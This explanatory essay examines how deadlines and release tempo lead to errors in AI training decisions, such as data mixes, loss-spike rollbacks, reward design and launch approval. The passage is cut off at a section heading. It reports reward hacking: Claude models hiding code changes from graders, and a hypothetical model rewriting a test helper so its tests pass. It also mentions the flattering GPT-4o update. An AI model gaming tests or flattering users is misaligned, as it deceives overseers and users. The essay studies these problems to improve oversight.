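# Time pressure and organizational tempo as causes of errors in AI model training decisions

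## How a model is trained and where people decide

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Developers train the model rather than writing out its behavior as rules. They run a learning procedure over enormous amounts of data, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores better on some measure. The procedure runs by itself for days or weeks at a time, but people pick the data, write the scoring rules, judge whether an odd result matters and choose which version to release to the public. A training decision is a human choice of this kind that shapes a model during training.

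Time pressure and organizational tempo can both rush these decisions. Time pressure means having less time for a decision than the person making it thinks it needs, with consequences for being late. Organizational tempo is the rate at which an organization starts, changes and ships work, whether or not a deadline is near. The damage from a rushed decision depends a good deal on the stage of training, because a team can undo some decisions in a day and others only by repeating weeks of computing.

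### Pretraining and the data mix

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. The large companies publish little about this stage, so the best information comes from open projects. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models from start to finish. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on about 1.9 trillion more in mid-training, a bridging stage with more carefully chosen data and much longer documents.

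The main human decision in pretraining is the data mix, meaning how much of each kind of text the model sees. Pretraining uses most of the computing power, so testing several mixes at full size is impractical. Developers test them on small models and extrapolate. The K2 Team picked its mix by the scores it predicted for full-scale models, which led it to use more web text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, an account of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, explain that these trials can mislead because small models do no better than chance on some tasks, and because the gap between two candidates can be smaller than the noise in the test. They responded by pooling related tasks and by enlarging or dropping the noisy ones.

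A poor data mix is among the hardest errors to reverse. The team can add better data later, but it can fully undo the choice only by repeating the run. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Pretraining and the stages attached to it took about 47 of those days. A flaw that shows only once the model has become an assistant could therefore go unnoticed for six weeks or more. To shorten that wait, the Olmo team also judged candidate mid-training mixes by how well the resulting model responded to later training.

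### Continuing or rolling back

During a run, the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. If something odd happens, the team can return to an earlier checkpoint or continue the run. The K2-Horizon release includes 380 checkpoints.

The usual anomaly in pretraining is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's prediction error. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's account of an earlier model, describes measuring spikes against a running median of the loss. The team let training continue through one narrow spike and rolled back to a checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. Rolling back discards all the computation done since the checkpoint. Continuing discards nothing that day, but if a real fault caused the spike, all later training builds on it, and each further day adds to the work that a rollback would discard.

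An easier option is to skip the batch of data that seems to have set off the spike and continue training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested this by skipping any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent norm and restoring an earlier state of the optimizer, the part of the software that calculates each adjustment to the weights. The spikes came back, even when the experimenters went back one state further. They concluded that the instability lay in the model's weights and the optimizer's state, and that skipping batches only postponed it. The result concerns fast spikes and may not hold for every anomaly, but it shows that a temporary fix can look permanent for a while, which could mislead a team that has a reason to stop investigating.

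### Post-training and the reward

Post-training turns the general text predictor into a usable assistant or agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. An RL environment packages a task with its tools and scoring rule, and the grader is the program or model that scores an attempt. For its largest model, the K2 Team used RL to train five specialists in fields such as search and scientific reasoning, merged them into one model in a few minutes, and closed the remaining gaps with fine-tuning. All this took 13.3 days of logged running time. Post-training Olmo 3 took about nine days, including repeats of each stage with different settings. Post-training is quick enough to redo that developers can change their minds far more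 often than in pretraining.

People mainly decide the reward, meaning which qualities earn a high score and how much each one counts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes rating answers on correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, among other things. OpenAI's developers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one updated model. Combining changes that each looked good can do harm, which was the company's early explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025.

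A model can also earn a high score without doing what the task was meant to require, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that during some training exercises its Claude models hid code changes from the automated grader to pass. When the company later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the records of such sessions and asked it to summarize the work, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. Running this simple check can therefore expose most such cases. Other reward errors come from the material given to the grader. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders score the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts.

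Staff can delete a faulty reward quickly, but a model that has already trained on it keeps the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit in several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The staff who checked did not find the level alarming. Use rose again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and staff traced it to a personality setting called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of the word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage that personality gave higher scores to answers with creature words. The reuse of model outputs as training examples probably helped the habit spread to ordinary conversation.

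OpenAI addressed the cause by removing the reward and filtering the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so for that model the company added an instruction to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of the creatures, which treated only the symptom. Developers face the same choice throughout training, and treating the symptom is nearly always quicker. Goblins are harmless, but a reward that favored something less conspicuous might have gone unnoticed for longer than four months.

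### Evaluation, internal use and release

Developers test checkpoints during training. A safety evaluation tests whether a model can or does behave dangerously. Companies report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and known problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests on several checkpoints, including some deliberately left without safety training. Different checkpoints were strongest in different dangerous fields, so Anthropic counted the highest score that any of them reached. Staff and some outside customers also tried the model before release, and Anthropic used their experience in its assessment.

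At Anthropic, specialist teams write a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, and a separate team criticizes it. The separate team is an example of a second reviewer, a person or system that checks someone else's decision before it takes effect. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide which level of protection the model needs.

People also make a less visible decision about which test results can stop a launch. OpenAI said that in spring 2025, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and it used tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The company has since promised to let behavior problems block a launch too.

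Release is easier to reverse than most earlier steps, at least for a model that runs on the developer's own machines. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in about 24 hours. In June 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, the company pulled a version of o4-mini less than a week after deployment because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. A developer cannot recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights. Quick reversal also depends on noticing the problem. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2, a product setting that involves no training, and did not correct it until February 4.

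### A launch on Thursday, or twice as many environments

Suppose a team plans to launch a model on Thursday, and on Tuesday an evaluation gives a strange result. The team thinks it needs a week to find the cause, but a delay would upset customers and disrupt a marketing plan. The team is under time pressure, which ends once the launch is over.

Suppose a second team adds twice as many RL environments this month as last month, with the same people checking them. No deadline is near, and a reviewer looking at any one environment may feel no hurry, but either each environment gets half the attention or some get none. This team's problem is tempo, so it would not benefit from postponing Thursday's launch as the first team would.

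The same difference matters for buffers, the arrangements that keep schedule pressure from affecting safety-relevant decisions. A hold, a fixed wait before a model moves to its next stage of use, gives time back to one decision. A freeze interrupts the flow of new work, because the team accepts no changes to a system while checking or repairing it.

### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can count a company's model releases, though not its environments. The community-maintained site endoflife.date lists new Claude models on six dates in 2025, an average of 55 days apart, and on twelve dates in 2026 up to November 9, an average of 25 days apart. Anthropic's *Release notes* give the same dates from October 2025 to October 2026.

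Much of that change comes from a wider range of products. Within Opus, the one line that runs through both years with the most versions, the intervals shortened less:

| Model | Release date | Days since previous Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22, 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 |
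| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 |

OpenAI releases models at a similar rate. The endoflife.date page *OpenAI API models* lists nine new version numbers after GPT-5 in August 2025, up to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, an average of one every 52 days. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days after GPT-6 Sol.

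These intervals are about as long as all of Olmo 3's training, and Olmo 3 is presumably far smaller than any of these models. Work on successive versions therefore almost certainly overlaps, and a company can learn something from one release too late to use it in the next, as happened with the goblins. The dates alone do not prove that anyone rushed, since a company with more staff and more computers can release more often with the same care. Both companies released models on February 5 and September 22, 2026, but these matches mean little, because chance would produce roughly one in a year with about a dozen Anthropic release dates and two dozen OpenAI ones.

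### Showing that hurry caused an error

Claims that hurry caused a particular error rest on evidence of three grades.

The people involved may say that time pressure caused an error. Their account is valuable because they know what they skipped, though people also blame time pressure for mistakes they would have made anyway. The admission has to cover both the hurry and the error. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that staff had used the model to debug its own evaluation software and to "fix issues under time pressure". The company called this a potential risk and judged that it had not been a significant one in this case. Anthropic therefore acknowledged the hurry but did not report a resulting error.

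More often, the evidence is consistent with time pressure but also with other causes. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it understood the goblin habit, when it was releasing a new version about every seven weeks. But the habit looked trivial, and a slower company might have ignored it just as long. OpenAI's account does not mention deadlines.

The best evidence that hurry causes errors comes from comparing hurried decisions with similar unhurried ones, because only a comparison can show how much hurry adds to the error rate. The comparison is most convincing when the deadline falls on some cases and not others for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Most existing comparisons come from drug regulation, patent examination and software.

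Studying only failures can make hurry look like a cause of errors when it isn't. Suppose a company makes 200 training decisions in a year, 160 of them in a hurry, and 5% go wrong whether hurried or not. It will have eight hurried failures and two unhurried ones. Anyone who reads the ten post-mortems will find hurry in 80% of them and will probably blame it, even though it didn't raise the failure rate. They won't see the 152 hurried decisions that went well, because companies rarely publish accounts of those. Warnings have the same problem. A tester's unease seems justified after a failure, but nobody records how often testers felt uneasy about models that turned out fine.

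The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A team in a hurry checks less, so it may find fewer of its own mistakes, and undiscovered mistakes do not get post-mortems.

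## How hurry changes one person's judgment

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of undiscovered mistakes because the experimenter knows the right answer. The experimenter also decides who has to hurry. In most of these experiments, people who decide faster make more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, the trade-off appears in virtually all types of decision, and even in insects.

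### Stopping sooner

The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person choosing between two answers collects evidence gradually, and each piece moves a running total toward one answer or the other. The evidence is noisy, so some of it points the wrong way. Each answer has a boundary, and the person gives the answer whose boundary the total reaches first. Two typical tasks are deciding whether a string of letters such as LOMNE is an English word and deciding whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016, *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*).

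The drift, v, is the average speed at which the evidence moves toward the right answer, and s is the amount of noise. The boundary separation, a, measures how much evidence the person wants before answering. A hurried person lowers a. For someone who starts halfway between the boundaries, the formulas that Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give for errors and time come to:

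error rate = 1 / (1 + e^(va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/2v) × tanh(va/2s²)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. The first formula gives odds of e^(va/s²) to 1 for a right answer. In the example below, v and s both equal 1, and halving the separation lowers the odds from about 20 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1.

| Boundary separation (a) | Mean decision time | Error rate |
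|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.99 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1.36 | 4.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 18.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 32.1% |

Cutting *a* from 3 to 1.5 saves about two-thirds of the time and nearly quadruples the errors. Raising it from 3 to 6 more than doubles the time and prevents fewer than five errors per hundred decisions.

These numbers are only illustrative. Researchers built the model for quick, simple choices, and *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* cites its use on a task lasting several seconds as an exception. The model also leaves out decisions about what to look at and whom to ask, which someone spending an afternoon on a strange training result has to make.

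Deciding faster is sometimes the better choice, even in the model. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) uses a common measure, the number of correct decisions per unit of time, including the wait before the next decision. If that wait is 1 unit, the hasty person in the example (a = 1.5) gets about 55 decisions right in 100 units of time, and the careful one (a = 3) only 40. If the wait is 10 units, the careful person does slightly better, with 8.4 against 7.8. But this measure counts a wrong answer only as a missed success. A wrong answer about a data mix can waste weeks of computing, which is a reason to be much more careful than this measure alone would justify.

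A deadline might also make one answer more convenient, such as that an anomaly is harmless. In the model, a person with this bias starts nearer to the boundary for that answer. Suppose the anomaly is serious and the person starts 0.5 closer to "harmless". By the general formula of Srivastava and colleagues, the error rate rises from 4.7% to 13.3% for the careful person and from 18.2% to 58.6% for the hasty one, who would then be wrong more often than right.

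Experiments with longer tasks suggest that hurry changes which evidence people look at and how they weigh it, as well as how soon they stop. The account so far assumes that only the stopping time changes.

### Looking at less

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked 16 students to make 40 choices, each among four gambles with four possible outcomes. A computer screen showed the four probabilities and 16 payoffs as covered boxes. Students uncovered a box by moving the mouse onto it, so the software could record what each student looked at and for how long. Half the choices had no time limit and half had a 15-second limit, in random order.

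Without a time limit, the students opened boxes 35.0 times per choice, reopening many of the 20. With 15 seconds, they opened boxes 16.7 times, so on average at least three stayed shut. They also spent less time on each item (0.49 seconds instead of 0.67) and gave slightly more of their attention to the most likely outcome. Their method shifted slightly toward comparing all the gambles on one outcome before going on to the next.

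Payne and colleagues scored the choices on a scale where 0 is as good as picking at random and 1 means always picking the gamble with the highest expected value. The time limit lowered the average score from 0.62 to 0.48. Nearly all of the loss came in the first half of the session, and by the last 20 choices the students did about as well with the limit as without it. In a second experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They worked faster and opened fewer boxes, but kept the same method and lost no accuracy overall. Payne and colleagues suggest that people first speed up, then look at less information, and switch to a simpler method only when the pressure is severe.

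Switching to a simpler method can be the right choice. For one kind of problem in a computer simulation from the same work, a method that weighed every fact about every option scored a perfect 1.0 with unlimited time, but only about 0.2 under the tightest limit. A cruder method eliminated every option that fell short on the most important feature, then moved to the next feature. Its score dropped only from 0.69 to 0.56. The thorough method did badly because it ran out of time before looking at all the options.

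People at work usually lose something with each extra day they take, rather than being cut off after 15 seconds. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced what people could earn. People generally adapted fairly well, but when delay was costly, those told to concentrate on accuracy earned less than those told to save effort. Telling a hurried person to be careful may therefore do little good unless the person also gets more time or a better method.

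### Settling on a first impression

People often give too much weight to what they learn first, whereas the drift-diffusion model weights early and late evidence equally until the person stops. In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, Kruglanski and Freund (1983) studied this tendency in three experiments with 200 high school students and 144 teacher trainees. The experiments covered the primacy effect, in which early information about someone dominates the final impression; ethnic stereotyping; and anchoring, in which an estimate stays close to the first number a person considers. They expected time pressure to strengthen all three, since a hurried person becomes less aware of other explanations and conflicting evidence, and the fear of being judged wrong to weaken them.

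A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, supported the same account of first impressions in three more experiments, one of which varied the time pressure. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) later separated two tendencies, "seizing" on an answer as soon as possible and then "freezing" on it. Freezing could still do harm after the deadline has passed. An engineer who decides in a hurry on Tuesday that a bug in the test caused an odd score may blame the same bug for another odd score on Friday, even with plenty of time to investigate.

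Accountability may help. *On Leaping to Conclusions When Feeling Tired* found that students who had just sat a long final exam relied more on first impressions than rested students did, but not when they had to answer for their judgments. This is only indirect evidence about hurry, since the experiment tested tiredness. Kruglanski and Freund also expected time pressure to make a bigger difference among people who feared evaluation, presumably because the others would settle on a judgment early even without it. If so, accountable people judge better overall, but hurry can still make their judgment much worse.

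### Failing to notice, or noticing and going on

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) tested whether people in a hurry stop to help a stranger. Students at Princeton Theological Seminary prepared a short talk and then walked to another building to record it. An assistant told some students that they were already late, told others to go right over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned.

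Five of the eight students with time to spare (63%) offered some kind of help, compared with ten of the 22 in the middle group (45%) and one of the ten who were late (10%). One more helper in the late group would have doubled its rate. The experiment is decent evidence that hurry reduces helping, but with only 40 students, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

About half of the talks were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveler helps an injured stranger whom two others have passed by. Of the students preparing that talk, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those preparing a talk about careers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out that thinking about ethics has an effect.

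The interviews afterwards are more useful for understanding training decisions. Almost all the late students mentioned that the man might have needed help, but some said they had not seen it that way as they walked past. Others seem to have noticed and decided to go on, and they arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson explain this second group's behavior as a conflict between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who was depending on them to get to the other building quickly. A checklist or a reminder might help someone who doesn't notice a problem, but someone who notices it and feels bound to colleagues who are waiting probably needs permission to be late.

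### Experts and familiar patterns

Students choosing among unfamiliar gambles may be a poor guide to how professionals behave. Klein (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, argues that experienced people often make what he calls recognition-primed decisions. They recognize a situation as one of a familiar kind, and a suitable action comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out and, if they foresee no trouble, go ahead. Because they don't compare options, a shortage of time should hurt them less.

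Chess is useful for studying how hurry affects judgment because players of known strength play both slow and fast games. Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) found that strict time limits did little harm to the quality of strong players' moves. But *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) found that differences in strength between players predicted results less well under tighter time limits, which suggests that strong players also depend on slow calculation. In *Do Not Fear Your Opponent*, Fernandez Slezak and Sigman discuss evidence that even grandmasters blunder more when short of time, but that skill still has a strong effect on who wins.

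The type of problem also matters. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), less skilled players had more trouble with short-term tactics than with long-term strategy, especially under time pressure. Experience probably prevents some of the harm from hurrying, mainly where people can recognize the answer without working it out.

People have much less chance to build this kind of experience with training anomalies. A chess player sees the whole board, plays thousands of games and soon finds out who won. Someone who trains large models may see many loss spikes, and could well learn to tell a narrow one from a cluster of wide ones. But a team that rolls back never learns what would have happened if it had continued. The feedback can even be misleading. In the loss-spike experiment described earlier, skipping a batch of data seemed to work until the spikes returned, and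 a team that had turned to other work by then might remember it as a success.

Reward hacking is even harder to judge quickly. Some forms are common enough to recognize, such as a model changing the tests it has to pass. But each new model and RL environment can produce new forms, and a reviewer who wrongly passes a transcript may never learn of the mistake. The chess results therefore give some reason to trust quick judgments about routine faults, but very little reason to trust them about unfamiliar ones.

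### Judging a flagged transcript

An engineer has forty minutes left to approve a checkpoint for release. An automated monitor has flagged a transcript from reinforcement learning, in which the model had to repair a function that handles dates. The model rewrote a helper file that the tests depend on, explaining that the file was outdated, and every test then passed. The file may have been outdated, or the model may have made the tests easier, which would be reward hacking. To find out, the engineer would have to compare the old and new files and read other attempts at the same task, which would take about two hours.

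The evidence is ambiguous, so in the drift-diffusion model the drift is low. With a drift (v) of 0.5 instead of 1, the error rate is already 18% at a boundary separation of 3, and halving the separation raises it to 32%. The engineer's real error rate could be quite different, but hurry adds to a risk that is already high. If answering "harmless" also lets the launch go ahead, a small bias toward that answer could determine the engineer's decision.

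The engineer will probably skip the slow checks and look for a shortcut, and some shortcuts are much better than others. Asking a second model what changed between the old helper file and the new one would take a few minutes and might settle the question. The explanation in the transcript is less trustworthy, because training rewarded the first model for passing. The gamble experiments also suggest that practice helps, so an engineer who has already judged some transcripts under time pressure, then learned which ones were hacks, would probably choose better shortcuts.

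The order in which the engineer reads the evidence also affects the judgment. If the engineer first reads the model's explanation that the file was out of date, a new helper that accepts impossible dates may look like a careless slip. Starting with the monitor's warning could cause the opposite mistake, making an honest repair look like cheating. Comparing the two files before reading either account would reduce both risks.

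The engineer might also treat the flag as one more item to clear before five o'clock, and only realize the next day that the model may have learned to cheat. Or the engineer might suspect this straight away and still approve the checkpoint because a dozen colleagues are waiting. In that case, more training in spotting reward hacking would not help, since the engineer already suspects it.

An experienced engineer would do better with the common tricks, because someone who has read hundreds of these transcripts will look at the rewritten helper first, even in a hurry. But if the model has found a new way to cheat, the transcript may contain nothing familiar, and the engineer could pass it quickly and confidently.

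## How busy teams read warning signs during training

Several people usually watch a large training run, and each takes cues from the others. The engineer with the flagged transcript might feel uneasy about the rewritten helper file, then see colleagues drafting the launch announcement and assume somebody has already looked into it. Those colleagues may be drafting it because the engineer has not objected.

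Organizational researchers call this sensemaking. People form a story of what is happening, act on it, and may revise it as results come in. Weick (1993), in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, separates sensemaking from decision making. Teams face the decision to continue a run or roll it back only once they suspect that something is wrong. Acting on a story tests it, since the results may contradict it, but also entrenches it, because people interpret the results in light of what they are already doing.

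### The fire at Mann Gulch

On August 5, 1949, 15 smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute to remote fires) landed at Mann Gulch in Montana and joined a ranger already fighting a fire there. They expected a "10:00 fire", one they could surround by ten the next morning. The flames soon looked too fierce for that. But one man was taking photographs, and the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped for a quick meal with the ranger. According to Weick, the others concluded from this that the fire could not be very serious. Dodge had just sent the crew across the gulch because he feared the forest near their landing place was a death trap.

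The fire then jumped the gulch ahead of them. Dodge turned the crew uphill, told them to drop their tools, lit a new fire in front of them and ordered them to lie down where it had burned. None of this fitted what the crew had believed about the fire, and nobody joined him. Dodge survived in the ashes, two others escaped through a gap in the ridge, and the other 13 men died.

Weick took the facts from a book by Norman Maclean, who interviewed the two surviving crew members nearly 30 years after the fire. Nobody could ask the dead men what they had made of the photographs, so Weick's analysis of that is partly guesswork. A blogger worries in *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015) about whether Weick's analyses are right, given how much theory and advice scholars have based on them. Mann Gulch illustrates well how people can mistake calm behavior for evidence, but it is weak proof that this mistake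 killed the crew.

### Why teams carry on

Barton and Sutcliffe (2009), in *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum*, asked why teams fail to change course once they are under way. They define dysfunctional momentum as continuing toward an original goal without reexamining it, despite signs that one should. Their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Learning When to Stop Momentum*, describes a fire crew that was burning off 300 overgrown acres in New Mexico in May 2000. A tiny patch of flame flared up again each time the crew thought they had put it out. It eventually escaped, burned about 47,000 acres and destroyed 300 homes and laboratory buildings.

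In a training team, the process might go like this:

1. The team agrees on a plan and divides up the work.
2. A small problem appears. Someone fixes it or explains it, then goes back to work.
3. More problems appear, often to different people, and each seems too minor to justify interrupting everyone.
4. Because nobody interrupts, nobody puts the problems together and asks whether the plan still makes sense.

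A team can miss a serious fault even when everyone judges sensibly. Suppose a run has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and the fault makes a certain kind of odd result twice as likely. One odd result raises the chance of a fault to about 10%, and five independent ones raise it to 63%. If five people each see one of these results and don't tell each other, they will all think the run is probably fine, and only someone who knows about all five results would want to stop it.

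Barton and Sutcliffe interviewed 28 people involved in fighting wildfires. They found that people had to notice early warning signs before they would change course, but noticing wasn't enough. Teams reconsidered when someone said they were worried or actively asked for other views. Institutional pressure and self-interest affected whether a team then changed course. Similarly, some of the hurried seminary students in the experiment seem to have noticed the man in the doorway and walked on. We can't tell from these interviews, or from post-mortems, how often momentum causes accidents.

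strategy+business' *The Need for Midcourse Corrections* draws the lesson that organizations should interrupt themselves deliberately. Interruptions are expensive, though. An hour's meeting of ten people uses ten hours of work, and a team three days from a launch has few to spare. A fast tempo could have a similar effect without any deadline. If the next project starts as soon as the last one ends, people lose the quiet days in which they might have compared notes. Barton and Sutcliffe did not measure either effect, so the link to hurry is an inference.

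### Too much commitment, or too little

Stopping to reconsider only helps if the team then finds the right explanation. *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how people look for that explanation in a crisis, based on an experiment with 39 anesthesia residents. Each resident treated a computer-controlled mannequin that represented a woman who urgently needed her appendix removed. Her oxygen level began to fall. Several explanations were plausible, including an asthma attack and a collapsed lung, but the cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube.

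Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, an earlier version of the work, sort the doctors into four groups:

| How they worked | Doctors | Diagnoses considered (average) | Different treatment steps per diagnosis (average) | Doctors who fixed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 0 |
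| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated doctors settled on a wrong diagnosis early and returned to it ten times on average. The vagabonding doctors jumped from one plausible diagnosis to the next without properly testing any. Considering more alternatives, the usual advice against tunnel vision, would not have helped the 17 vagabonding doctors, who already considered more than the successful ones did.

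In the model, a doctor has a leading diagnosis with a plausibility, P, between 0 and 1. The doctor works through tests and treatments, and these gradually produce evidence, C, which moves toward 1 if the diagnosis is right and toward 0 if it is wrong. The more plausible the diagnosis already seems, the less weight, W, the doctor gives to the evidence:

W = (1 − P)^k

new plausibility = W × C + (1 − W)

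The number k is the strength of the doctor's bias toward the leading diagnosis. In the second formula, whatever weight the evidence loses goes to the diagnosis. This creates a reinforcing loop, because confidence makes the doctor discount the evidence, which raises confidence further. Two processes counter the loop. Testing produces evidence that can disprove a wrong diagnosis, and an alternative gains plausibility while the problem remains unsolved. If the alternative becomes more plausible than the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts its tests from the beginning.

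A doctor might have a confidence of 0.8 in a diagnosis and see evidence of 0.3, which is mostly against it. The last column of the table shows the results when Morrison and colleagues ran the model for 25 simulated minutes, with the first three diagnoses wrong and the fourth right.

| Bias (k) | Weight on the evidence | New plausibility | Result of the full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.86 | Keeps the first, wrong diagnosis |
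| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.69 | Drops three wrong diagnoses and keeps the right one |
| 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.45 | Drops every diagnosis, including the right one |

With the strongest bias, evidence against the diagnosis makes the doctor more confident. Under the model's equations and standard settings, confidence in the first diagnosis rises from 0.5 to 0.93 over the 25 minutes as evidence against it accumulates. With the medium bias, the doctor drops that diagnosis after 3.9 minutes and 39% of the tests, and with the weakest bias, after 2.6 minutes and 28% of the tests. Dropping a diagnosis this quickly does no harm when it is wrong, but the right one also takes time to confirm.

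Some stubbornness is therefore useful, especially when tests are slow. Morrison and colleagues found that faster testing could make up for a doctor's weak bias, because the evidence arrived before the doctor switched to another explanation. Tests on a training run are often slow. If each explanation of an anomaly takes two days to check and someone proposes a better one every morning, a team that always follows the latest idea will never finish a test.

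The model fits partly because Morrison and colleagues designed it to reproduce the doctors' behavior. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same patterns, and they leave the effect of time pressure to future research. Experiments by Kruglanski and Freund suggest that hurry makes people settle on an explanation too early, but a hurried team might also abandon a good explanation because its test won't finish before the next meeting.

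### OPT-175B and three months of computing time

In 2022, Meta released the full logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, so that others could build on the work (Meta AI, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, 2022). The methods are now old, but the logbook shows how unclear warning signs can be during training.

*Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), an unofficial set of workshop notes, summarizes a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the model's developers. The team had five engineers and about 1,000 processors for three months. They calculated that they needed 33 days of continuous training, which left about two months to design and tune everything. In the first month they made about ten false starts, changing one setting after another and often changing it back. They had no formal process for systematic experiments and made most decisions by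 debate.

This looks a little like vagabonding, but it may also have been a sensible way to explore a problem that few people had faced before. The notes do not list the time limit as the cause of any particular mistake.

The main training run for the OPT-175B model lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, according to the web page *OPT-175B*. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimate more than 70 automatic ones. Together, that is about one restart every 14 hours. Each restart was a chance to check whether the run was healthy, but the engineer on call also had nearly 1,000 expensive processors sitting idle. Such an interruption probably focuses people on resuming the run.

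The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose and kept rising. The team usually went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. Some other fixes failed, such as switching to a simpler optimizer, which soon stopped making progress and was replaced with the old one. But by acting on their early guesses, the team noticed that two internal measurements tended to go wrong when the loss diverged, and they began to choose restart points where both looked healthy.

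Acting on a wrong guess about the cause can also seem to confirm it. At the same workshop, Teague records, Aakanksha Chowdhery of Google described loss spikes in PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights. The spikes seemed to come from particular batches of data, so the team restarted training from before each spike and skipped a few batches. The data may have been at fault, but the later experiment on loss spikes showed that the absence of a spike after skipping batches doesn't prove it.

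### Small signs of large faults

The size of a warning sign can be a poor guide to its importance. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, a public training record from the open Marin project, describes an early loss spike that did no harm and a later one that looked negligible in absolute terms. After the later spike, the loss never returned to its old level. The developers tried skipping the step and changing the optimizer before they changed the model's design. They had been slow to change the design partly because test runs at other model sizes, one of them larger, had gone smoothly.

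SmolLM3 had a fault that was even harder to notice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, trained this small model on 11 trillion tokens, according to its *SmolLM3* (2025). In *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the company's developers describe at length their late-night debugging, which they say published research usually leaves out.

One early problem was obvious because training kept slowing down. The developers traced this partly to the data-loading software, which they replaced. The more serious fault was in tensor parallelism, which splits a model across several processors. Each processor should have used its own seed, the number from which a computer generates random values, but *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that all of them used the same one. After one trillion tokens, the model was doing worse than the developers expected. Once they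 found the cause, they had to restart from the beginning because every checkpoint had the fault.

The fault was nearly invisible because the model was still learning. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook, the developers caught it only because they were comparing the model's progress rigorously. A busier team could easily have accepted a slightly disappointing model, especially as people can always find a reason for the disappointment. Restarting meant discarding about an eleventh of the planned training. Had the developers found the fault at nine trillion tokens, they would have been much more tempted to explain the scores away.

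### OpenAI releases a model that feels slightly off

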